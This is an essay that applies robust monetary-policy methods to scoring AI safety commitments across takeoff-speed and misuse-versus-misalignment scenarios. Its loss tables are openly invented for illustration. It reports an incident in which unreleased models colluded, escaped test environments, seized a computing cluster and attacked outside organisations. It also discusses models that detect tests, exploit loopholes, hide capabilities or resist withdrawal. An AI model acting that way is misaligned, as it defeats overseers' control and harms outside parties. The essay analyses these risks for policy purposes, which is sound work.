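Minimax protects against the worst model on the list, and Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, measured how much performance is given up for that protection. They worked with four models of the euro area that the European Central Bank uses for policy analysis. Expectations are largely backward-looking in one model, while households and firms plan ahead in another. The other two fall in between and differ in how wages are set, which makes inflation more persistent in one than in the other.

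They compared the minimax rule with the rule that has the lowest average loss under equal weights:

| Weight on output (λ) | Reduction in worst loss | Increase in average loss | Weight on the persistent-inflation model that would justify minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 17% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 9% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 96.1% |

The last column addresses the economist Christopher Sims's criticism that worst-case policies can imply unreasonable beliefs. To check this, Kuester and Wieland worked backwards from the minimax rule to the weights that would lead a Bayesian to choose it. Nearly all the weight has to go on the in-between model with more persistent inflation. The rest goes to the backward-looking model, and the other two models get none.

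As with the mixed model in Levin and Williams's test, this happens because the persistent-inflation model has the highest loss even under its own best rule. Inflation in that model has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 in the backward-looking model. A large loss also counts heavily in an ordinary average, so the equal-weights rule already favors the rule that suits that model. Minimax therefore has little room to improve on equal weights, which is why the worst loss falls by only 7 percent.

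Much of the loss from using a robust rule occurs in the backward-looking model. Kuester and Wieland measure this loss by how much the standard deviation of inflation would have to rise, with everything else unchanged, to do as much harm as using the wrong rule. In the backward-looking model with λ at 1, it would have to rise by 0.32 percentage points for the equal-weights rule and 0.77 for the minimax rule. Setting ρ slightly too high under the minimax rule would also sharply increase the loss in this model, whereas small mistakes do little harm under the equal-weights rule.

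Kuester and Wieland propose a middle course:

choose *r* to minimize (1 − *e*) × (weighted average loss) + *e* × (worst loss)

The number *e*, between 0 and 1, measures how much insurance the policymaker wants. In their example, *e* is 0.5 and the policymaker is almost sure that the in-between model with less persistent inflation is right. The resulting rule does well in that model and in the persistent-inflation one. But in the backward-looking model, the loss is still equivalent to 0.51 to 0.78 percentage points of inflation, about as much as under minimax. In this example, mixing an average with a worst case does little to improve results in a model that is neither the policymaker's favorite nor the worst case.

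### Why some robust rules are aggressive

A rule can also fail in models close to the one it was designed for. Onatski and Williams used the backward-looking US model to find the rule that would withstand the widest range of shocks, whatever their form. Its coefficients were 3.10 on inflation and 1.41 on the output gap, much higher than Taylor's 1.5 and 0.5.

They then changed the model's coefficients. The economy could become unstable under this "extremely robust" rule even when the changes stayed inside a 20 percent confidence region around the estimates, and so were hardly detectable in the data. A version of Taylor's rule kept the economy stable throughout at least a 60 percent region. The more strongly a central bank responds, the more it matters how much output reacts to interest rates. Treating every error as an arbitrary shock leaves out that connection.

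Onatski and Williams then estimated the model's likely errors from data and separated fast-moving errors from slow-moving ones. The slow-moving errors caused most of the damage. In this model, output above its trend raises inflation permanently unless the central bank acts, so a small error that lasts for many years can push inflation far from its target. A policymaker who wants to guard against this has to respond strongly.

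To see how much this mattered, they allowed only errors that play out over 6 to 32 quarters, roughly the length of a business cycle. The minimax coefficients fell from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.5 and 0.5, which are Taylor's values. The Bayesian rules changed much less, because slow errors count for less in an average than in a worst case.

Onatski and Williams prefer the results that exclude slow errors. They argue that economists built this model to explain short-run fluctuations, so it isn't suited to studying very slow changes. That is a fair point about the model, but slow changes may still do harm. A central bank that worries about them would need a model that can describe them.

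### The output gap as officials saw it

The tests by Levin, Williams and their colleagues assume that the central bank knows the current output gap. In practice, the bank first has to estimate the economy's trend, and a change in the trend is hard to tell from a temporary boom or slump as it happens.

That is why Taylor's rule would have done little to prevent the policy failure of the 1970s. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) showed this using the data published during that decade.

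The size of the harm depends on β. Suppose officials believe that output is 6 percent below trend when it is only 2 percent below. Taylor's rule, where β is 0.5, then sets the interest rate 2 percentage points too low. The best rule for Levin and Williams's backward-looking model, where β is 1.5, sets it 6 points too low. Either mistake encourages spending and adds to inflation.

Orphanides, Porter and colleagues (1999) simulated errors like those in past revisions to the output gap in the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. The errors made economic performance substantially worse. Responding less to the gap helped somewhat, though a small response was still best in most cases. Ignoring the level of the gap and responding to output growth was better only under extreme conditions.

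The problem extends beyond the 1970s and the United States. In *Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy*, Grigoli, Herman and colleagues found that economists at the International Monetary Fund tend to overestimate how far output is below trend, especially in recessions. First estimates remain uncertain for several years.

Levin and colleagues found that rules that ignore the output gap can do very badly, but a strong response to it turns measurement errors into policy errors. To limit those errors, central banks can respond weakly to the gap, or respond to the change in economic activity instead of its level. If officials misjudge the gap by the same 4 points in two successive quarters, the error cancels when they subtract one quarter's estimate from the other's.

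### Rules and discretion at the Federal Reserve

John Williams, who worked with Levin on both of the studies above, now heads the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In a May 2025 speech, *Uncertainty and Robust Monetary Policy* (Williams, 2025), he took a fairly optimistic view of this research. He said that policies built for one model can go badly wrong in others, but that economists can generally find a policy that performs very well across models and gives up little compared with the protection it provides.

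Williams identifies two areas where fault tolerance can be low, so mistakes do a lot of damage. One is how the public forms its expectations of inflation. If inflation stays away from its target for long, people may stop believing in the target, so a robust policy responds more strongly to inflation than it otherwise would. The other is quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the unemployment rate the economy can sustain. When uncertainty about these quantities is very high, Williams recommends "difference rules", which raise or lower the interest rate in response to inflation and changes in economic activity.

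Federal Reserve economists were more guarded in a paper for the committee that sets US interest rates, which was reviewing its strategy in 2025. In *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*, Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025) conclude that no single simple rule keeps expected losses low in all settings. They illustrate this with two versions of a Taylor rule, one that adjusts the interest rate gradually and one that adjusts it at once, both starting from high inflation and low unemployment. If the economy develops as expected, the gradual rule keeps unemployment steadier. If a recession arrives, it cuts the rate too slowly, and unemployment rises further than under the other rule. Difference rules have the same weakness because they also adjust slowly when the outlook changes quickly.

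Garga and colleagues also explain why a central bank should respond cautiously to some kinds of uncertainty and forcefully to others. If the bank doesn't know how strongly its interest rate affects inflation, a large move makes the result more uncertain, so it should move less, as the economist William Brainard showed in 1967. But if it doesn't know how persistent inflation is, it should act forcefully, because inflation that has drifted away from its target may stay away if the bank waits.

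Both sources leave room for discretion, the freedom to depart from a rule when circumstances change. Williams thinks the right approach in practice blends rules and discretion. A robust policy performs acceptably in more circumstances, so officials have to improvise less often. The rule itself must also change from time to time, because it depends on features of the economy that change. Garga and colleagues want policy to be systematic yet flexible. Policy has more influence on expectations when the public can predict what the central bank will do, but a fixed formula cannot account for every unusual event.

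Garga and colleagues also show how a central bank can be flexible in a disciplined way. In one simulation, policymakers think a recession is likely and revise their estimate of its probability as data come in. They start with a lower interest rate than they would have chosen had they known no recession was coming. As the danger fades, they raise the rate above the path they would otherwise have followed, to make up for the earlier stimulus. The result differs from a simple average of the best policies for a recession and for normal times.

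This approach needs probabilities, and Garga and colleagues accept that policymakers may be unable to supply them. They are wary of worst-case methods too, because the results can depend heavily on the assumed worst case. Neither method covers possibilities that nobody has thought of. Williams says that robust policy does not settle the debate between rules and discretion or determine what officials should do in every situation.

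For a central bank, the research supports choosing a rule that works in several models over one tuned to a preferred model, and responding only weakly to poorly measured quantities. A committee with a single goal may still find no rule that all its members can accept. The Federal Reserve has an advantage because its mandate covers employment as well as prices.

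## What do the rival views of AI risk ask of a commitment?

The economists could test a rule because each of their models predicts what happens when a central bank follows it. People who disagree about AI risk seldom write their views as equations, but each view implies answers to practical questions, such as how much time will pass between the first warning and serious harm. Those answers determine what a commitment has to do.

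### Fast takeoff and its feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Because designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

The modern version starts from the size of the research workforce. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. A developer can run many copies of an AI system at once, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These AI researchers would help build better systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. GovAI thinks this loop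 could compress years of progress into months, even though research gets harder and some tasks are hard to automate. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic back the warning, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*.

For the loop to work, AI has to be good at choosing experiments as well as writing code. In a November 2026 essay, Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models came up with and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety, improving performance by 97 percent. Two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

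Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to superhuman very quickly. In both fields, AI can check its answers and practice thousands of times.

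Others expect it sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

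### Cotra's calculation

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argued in three steps that this implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves.

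The first step separates ideas from chips. Researchers often measure progress in "effective compute", *E*:

*E* = *M* × *C*

*C* is the computing power a developer uses to train a model. *M* stands for "compute multipliers", the better algorithms and designs that get more out of the same chips. AI research assistants raise *M*, but they don't give the company more chips. If *M* used to account for a share *s* of the growth in *E*, then *M* must grow 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the overall pace by itself. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is one half, and 2.5 times if *s* is two thirds. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the measured speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

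The second step separates thinking from experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking only helps with part of the job. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two inputs matter equally:

pace of improvement in *M* ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, doubling this pace takes about four times as much labor, and tripling it takes about nine times as much.

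The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new one then takes more work. Hiring and extra chips used to make up for this, but hiring hasn't sped up to match, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra guesses that, after several months at the new pace, the speed-up in labor is now about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

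Making each researcher ten times faster helps more than having ten times as many researchers, because people in a large team have to wait for one another. Cotra compares the speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

Cotra's conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Some simple arithmetic shows where such a short time could come from. Suppose the pace is now double the old one, and that it will double again once AI has made as much progress as used to take a year. What happens after that depends on how much progress each further doubling needs:

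| Progress needed for each further doubling | First doubling takes | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same each time | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| Twice as much each time | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Four times as much each time | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |

In the top row, all later doublings happen within a single year, until a physical limit stops the process. In the bottom row, the loop still works but slows down. A single measurement showing that the pace has doubled is consistent with all three rows.

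Forecasts of short timelines do not depend entirely on compounding, however. Lifland and colleagues find that a straight-line extrapolation of the current pace still puts the automated AI researcher at around the end of 2027. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a one-time jump in speed could still bring superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029.

### Slow takeoff and its bottlenecks

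People who expect a slow takeoff can accept most of this arithmetic and still doubt that the loop will run away. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says the main disagreement is over a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and data. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a previous interview with Patel, Erdil guessed about 2045 for AI that could do everything a remote worker does, so the slower forecast has moved earlier too.

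One reason for doubt is that more researchers, human or AI, will eventually be waiting for the same chips. Economists often describe this with a formula called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on labor (*L*) and computing power for experiments (*K*), it gives:

pace = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into the one Cotra used, and the pace can rise without limit. If ρ is negative, scarce chips limit the pace. With *K* fixed at 1 and unlimited labor, the pace cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ), which is 32 when ρ is −0.2 and 4 when ρ is −0.5. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports a limit of about 30 when ρ is −0.2.

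A ceiling of 30 would still allow an enormous acceleration, but a ceiling of 4 would leave little room above the 2 to 3 times that Cotra thinks algorithms have already reached. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the ceiling, which nobody has measured well for this kind of work.

Rising cost is another reason for doubt. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, but adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

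Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects without being anything like a separate species. It argues that people and institutions limit how fast AI can change things, however capable the models become.

In September 2026, Narayanan applied the argument to AI research. Handing a task to AI, automating it, automating the whole process and making faster progress are different things, and none guarantees the next. In software, many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship products somewhat faster, but it's unclear whether users are better off, and the companies still need people. Narayanan expects the same in research, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

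Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck is good for safety because it gives people many chances to notice problems. The exception is a closed loop in which AI builds its successor without people. In Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, the "normal technology" view applies "unless and until" a loop of this kind appears.

### What the recent evidence settles

One argument for a slow takeoff has weakened since September. Naam saw no sign that progress was speeding up, and Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's public index of AI capabilities showed no recent speed-up as of August. But companies delay releasing their strongest models, and adding Anthropic's internal models to the data shows an acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

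The causes are harder for outsiders to judge. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the most useful evidence. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain away the measured speed-up. The redactions matter more for the next step, because they include the analysis of possible bottlenecks that Cotra and Erdil would need to settle their disagreement.

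Events may settle part of this disagreement. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

One can also accept part of the fast view. Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*: AI will soon speed up AI research dramatically, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. A developer's commitment depends mostly on the first two. Slow adoption in the wider economy gives society time to adapt, but offers little protection from a model that causes harm inside the company that built it.

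### Misuse and misalignment as predictions

If misuse is the main danger, harm requires a person to decide to cause it, get hold of a capable model and carry out a plan. Each step is a chance to intervene.

Fist and Khan argue that the balance between attack and defense differs by field. In cybersecurity, a developer can give a new model to defenders first so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Defense is harder in biology because AI models can already design working viral genomes, and nobody can patch human bodies like software. Faster AI progress would also leave less time to produce protective equipment.

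If misalignment is the main danger, the threat comes from the model itself, which can act as soon as its developer gives it tools and access. Fist and Khan describe this happening at OpenAI in July 2026, during training and internal testing. Instances of unreleased models that were supposed to be isolated found ways to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They shared software exploits, escaped their test environments, took control of an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked several outside organizations, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

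The two views also differ on how much to trust tests. Misuse tests check whether a model can help with something dangerous. Testers may miss a clever way of getting that help, but they can improve their methods by studying what attackers do. Testing for misalignment means finding out what a model would do when nobody is checking, and a model that recognizes the test can behave well until it is over. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. That weakens misuse tests as well, since a model could hide a dangerous ability.

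People also disagree about whether small failures will come before large ones. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan in Asterisk, Narayanan assumes that defenders can build up protections as stronger AI arrives, and that if this fails there will be a clear warning before it's too late. Cotra doubts that people can rely on some AI systems to keep others in check, because powerful misaligned systems might work together against human control.

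The OpenAI incident gives both Narayanan and Cotra some support. It was a serious warning that came before any catastrophe, as Narayanan would expect. It also involved many copies of a model cooperating to get around their restrictions, which is close to what Cotra feared. It doesn't show that the models had any lasting aim of their own, and a more capable model might not fail so visibly.

Some protections work no matter who or what causes the harm. In an introduction to Fist and Khan's essay, the blogger Noah Smith suggests that if AI can design "superviruses", it may be a secondary question whether a person, a cult or an AI agent releases one. Better security in biology laboratories would help in each case. The cause matters more for protections that control who may use a model, since a misaligned model can cause harm while a trusted employee is using it.

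### What each world demands

The table brings these answers together. The entries are judgments based on the arguments above, not measurements.

| | Slow takeoff, misuse | Slow takeoff, misalignment | Fast takeoff, misuse | Fast takeoff, misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning time** | Years, with small attacks first, though perhaps no small biological attack | Years, with visible failures in weaker models | Weeks or months, perhaps less than one round of tests | Weeks or months, with most signs visible only inside the company |
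| **Place of danger** | Among the public, after release or theft | Wherever people give the model access and authority | Among the public after release, and among thieves before it | Inside the company, before release |
| **Quality of test evidence** | Fairly good, and real cases of misuse help to correct it | Mixed, since tests catch clumsy failures better than hidden ones | Fairly good on the day, but soon out of date | Poor, and soon out of date |
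| **Reversibility** | Good for a model on the developer's servers, none for published weights | Good while people can still shut the model down and retrain it | Low, since attackers may act before the developer reacts | Very low once people lose control |
| **Effect of one developer slowing alone** | A delay until another developer offers the same ability | Less danger from that developer's models, and time for research that others can use | A short delay, as rivals catch up within months | Possibly decisive if that developer leads, otherwise small |

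**Warning time** depends mainly on takeoff speed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model brought a large jump in hacking ability, and Fist and Khan can't rule out that automated research would bring jumps of that size every week or even every day. No buffer between tests could cover jumps that frequent, so if takeoff is fast, a commitment needs protections that are ready before the test result comes in.

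**Where the danger arises** determines when the protections must start. In the fast misalignment world, that is before the company uses the model internally. Theft matters in both fast worlds. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company built an automated AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

The **quality of test evidence** affects who should bear the burden of proof. If tests are fairly good, a commitment can let the developer proceed until a test shows danger. But a reassuring result means less when a model may be hiding what it can do, so the commitment should then require other evidence of safety before the developer gives the model more freedom.

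**Reversibility** depends on what the developer has already released. *The future of AI*, a set of imagined futures from the European think tank CFG, includes a scenario in which progress is slow but a release still can't be reversed. A company publishes the weights of a capable model with built-in protection against harmful retraining. Before the end of the year, a research group removes the protection, and criminals start using uncensored copies that no government can recall. The scenario is fictional, but companies really can't take back published weights. In the fast misalignment world, even a model that never leaves the company's servers could become impossible to withdraw, because it might resist or have copied itself elsewhere.

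A developer that slows down alone reduces risk most when its own model is the main source of danger. If several companies can soon offer attackers the same help, one company's restraint only delays the harm. Linch writes that companies hesitate to slow down even when they see the danger, because each thinks its rivals are more reckless and fears letting them take the lead.

### Where the worlds ask for opposite things

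The sharpest conflict is over defenders' access to new models. If the danger is AI-assisted hacking and progress is slow, many defenders should get a new model early so they can repair their systems. If the danger is misalignment, early access would connect a model that nobody fully trusts to important systems in many organizations and have it look for weaknesses there. Tight restriction is safer in that case, but it leaves software unrepaired if the danger is hacking. Biological misuse also calls for restriction, so the conflict exists even among people who worry mainly about misuse.

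The rival views also conflict on whether to withhold a model from the public. Withholding it guards against misuse but frees up computing power that customers would have used. If the company uses that power for its own AI research, the danger from misalignment may grow. A slow release also gives outsiders less chance to find faults.

Disclosure raises a similar problem. In the fast misalignment world, governments and outside researchers need to know how quickly AI is speeding up research inside a company. But details of how the company does this could help rivals do the same, or help thieves decide what to steal. Anthropic gave the risk of helping rivals as a reason for its redactions. Sharing these details only with a few cleared evaluators would ease the conflict but not remove it, because everyone else would have to trust the evaluators' conclusions.

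### What the four worlds leave out

In all four worlds, the harm comes from an attacker or from a model that gets out of control. Harm could also come from a company or government that controls its model. Fist and Khan worry that faster progress would widen the gap between the models a company uses and those available to the public. One company might then gain a large advantage in hacking, persuasion or economic power. They call this speculative for AI, but point to the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a coup in Guatemala.

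A column for concentrated power would place the danger inside the company, as in the fast misalignment world, but tests for misalignment would not detect it, because the model would be doing what its owners want. Restricting a powerful model to a few people protects against misuse but makes this danger worse. A company that slowed down unilaterally would reduce the danger if it was the one pulling ahead.

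Conflict between states would change the last row most. The questions would become what happens when one country slows alone and whether its rival believes it has. Warning time would depend partly on spies and satellites, since a government may not let outsiders test its models. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about takeoff, but both think the United States should stop antagonizing China if a treaty may be needed. A commitment that treats the other country as the main threat could make such a treaty harder to reach.

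The last omission is a gradual loss of human influence, as people leave more and more decisions to AI. Bengio and colleagues place risks to human autonomy in a third category, systemic risks, alongside malicious use and malfunctions. The warning time would be long, but people might not recognize any single event as a warning. Testing one model would reveal little, because the harm would come from millions of people and organizations relying on many models. The loss would get harder to reverse each year as people lost skills and firms reorganized around AI. One developer slowing down would hardly affect it. A trigger based on what a model can do might never go off, so a commitment for this risk would have to be based on how much people depend on AI and whether they can still overrule it.

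## How would commitments be scored across the rival views?

To score commitments the way economists score interest-rate rules, someone has to assign each commitment a loss in each of the four worlds. Nobody has measured these losses, so the numbers in the example below are invented to show the method. They are not evidence about which real commitment is best.

The scorer must decide what counts as a loss before assigning numbers. The main candidates are severe harm, delayed benefits, false alarms and competitive position lost to less careful developers.

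### What the loss should count

Commitments are meant to prevent severe harm, which can be expressed as a probability or in money. Gan uses the probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, or $10 million per life. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting benefits to future generations.

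Delay can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, recalls a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the same point to everyone alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

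Those limits compare launching now with never launching, but a commitment usually only delays launch, which is a much smaller loss. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives, or roughly three quarters of one percent of the people alive, if superintelligence would have saved them all. Counting lives alone, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of universal death by more than three quarters of a percentage point. In Bostrom's fuller models, a delay of up to a few years is often best when the initial risk is high. These models cover only people alive today, so anyone who also counts future generations will put more weight on avoiding extinction.

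A false alarm is a trigger that goes off when the danger doesn't justify the response. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The value of the same response can therefore change over time. A false alarm also delays benefits, and the scorer must not count those months of delay twice. The rest of the harm is mostly lost trust, because people may ignore the next trigger after a damaging mistake.

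Losing ground to less careful developers matters because they may cause the harm that a careful developer avoided. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between a pause and an all-out race. The firm with the more capable technology sets the frontier, so the frontier keeps moving if only one firm pauses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that in such a case the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but adds that this has not happened yet.

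A company loses revenue and prestige when a rival overtakes it, but society may not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its model of competition between countries, where the winner's advantage goes to one side but uncontrolled superintelligence threatens both. A measure of society's loss should count a company's lost ground only where it makes harm more likely or puts power in worse hands.

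Adding these losses together requires an exchange rate. Gan describes a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and compares plans that put all of a lab's computing power into safety research for some months before development resumes. At Gan's central estimate of how productive safety research is, a cautious plan leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. A less cautious plan leaves an 8 percent chance, and customers lose 4.1 percent. Choosing between the plans means deciding whether lowering the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points is worth losing about 9 percent of the value of five years of services. Gan reports both figures without converting one into the other. The comparison also depends on the period chosen, since over two years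 customers lose all of the value under the cautious plan and about half under the less cautious one.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions like this because it handles unquantifiable harms and effects on the wider public badly. That is a good reason to show the parts of a score separately. The parts still need to be weighed, though, and Anthropic's policy already calls for its risk reports to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

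### Four commitments in four worlds

Suppose a group has agreed on its exchange rates and scores four commitments from 0, for no loss, to 100, for an irreversible catastrophe:

| Commitment | Slow misuse | Slow misalignment | Fast misuse | Fast misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safeguards before release | 10 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| B. Review before internal use | 35 | 15 | 55 | 50 |
| C. Stop training at any threshold | 50 | 45 | 45 | 48 |
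| D. Graded restrictions tied to the pace of progress | 20 | 25 | 40 | 60 |

Commitment A scores well against misuse because it keeps a dangerous model away from the public until safeguards work. It scores very badly in the fast misalignment world, where the harm starts inside the company before anyone checks the release.

B puts the check before employees or other AI systems start using the model. That helps against misalignment but does less to stop attackers from misusing a model after release.

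C stops training whenever a model reaches a danger threshold. The nearest real precedent is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in which Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. C's losses are high in every world, but their causes differ. Its loss of 50 points in the slow misuse world might consist of 5 points of severe harm, 25 of delayed benefits, 10 of false alarms and 10 of lost ground. In the fast misalignment world, more of the loss would be severe harm from developers who keep training.

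D tightens as progress speeds up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits of this general kind and rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's current policy also has a threshold based on pace. It is met when the company observes or expects models to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and automated research is a plausible cause.

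D has some theoretical support. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who learns about a technology both by watching it grow and by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The best worst-case guarantee comes from a cap on growth that changes as the regulator learns. If the company chooses to go slower than the cap, it keeps open the option of stopping later, which also benefits society. The guarantee covers uncertainty about what the company knows and wants, but not the dispute between the four worlds or a cap that the regulator tightens too late.

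### Which commitment wins

The three criteria that economists use to combine losses give these results, with the best score in each column in bold:

| Commitment | Average loss, equal weights | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42.5 | 90 | 42 |
| B | 38.75 | 55 | 25 |
| C | 47 | **50** | 40 |
| D | **36.25** | 60 | **12** |

D has the lowest average loss even though it isn't the best commitment in any world, because its regrets are all small. The lowest available losses in the four worlds are 10, 15, 30 and 48, and D's regrets, the amounts by which its losses exceed these, are 10, 10, 10 and 12 points. A is the best choice in both misuse worlds, but its regret in the fast misalignment world is 42 points.

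Minimax picks C, which has the worst average of the four. C's largest loss comes in the slow misuse world, where it loses 50 points and D loses 20. Some groups might still choose C over D, accepting 30 more points of loss there to save 12 in the fast misalignment world. *Robust Technology Regulation* shows that rules without the best worst-case guarantee can sometimes do arbitrarily worse if a developer learns about the technology in the least favorable way.

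Kuester and Wieland (2008) suggest scoring each option by a weighted mix of its average loss and its worst loss. In this example, D scores best if the worst loss gets less than a third of the weight, B scores best between a third and about 62 percent, and C scores best above that.

### How beliefs change the choice

Equal weights give fast misalignment a probability of 25 percent. Suppose its probability is *p* instead, and the other three worlds share the rest equally. A's average loss in those three worlds is 26.7, so its expected loss is 26.7(1 − *p*) + 90*p*. Doing the same for the others and finding where the lines cross gives:

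| Probability of fast misalignment | Best commitment |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | A |
| 5% to 40% | D |
| 40% to about 85% | B |
| Above about 85% | C |

D has the lowest expected loss across a wide range of probabilities for fast misalignment, so people can disagree a lot about that probability and still prefer the same commitment. Those who put it below 5 percent would want A. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds loss of control only weakly plausible, so some of its readers might be in this group. But it also argues that governance can't rest on probabilities alone when information is incomplete and the possible harm is so lopsided. Someone who accepts that argument and puts the probability at 4 percent might still choose D, because it raises their expected loss only slightly and cuts the loss in the fast misalignment world from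 90 to 60.

This calculation mixes two disputes, one about takeoff speed and one about whether misuse or misalignment is the main danger. To separate them, suppose the group thinks the two dangers are equally likely to be the main one, whatever the speed. D then has the lowest expected loss unless the probability of a fast takeoff exceeds about 88 percent. Erdil and Kokotajlo could both prefer D if we use their odds of a software-only singularity as the probability of a fast takeoff.

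Suppose the group thinks fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, whichever danger is the main one. A scores best if the probability that misalignment is the main danger is below about 31 percent, D scores best from there up to 60 percent, and B scores best above that. With these numbers, the choice depends more on the dispute over the danger than on the dispute over speed.

### Could counting one kind of harm leave no robust commitment?

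Levin and Williams found no robust interest-rate rule when the loss counted only inflation. An AI committee could define its loss in a similarly narrow way by counting harm from only one danger, or by counting severe harm but not the cost of preventing it.

Counting only one danger makes the choice look easier, because A and B each seem robust when the committee ignores the worlds in which that commitment does badly. If the committee drops the two misalignment columns, A is the best commitment in both remaining worlds. If it drops the misuse columns instead, B is the best in one remaining world and within two points of the best in the other.

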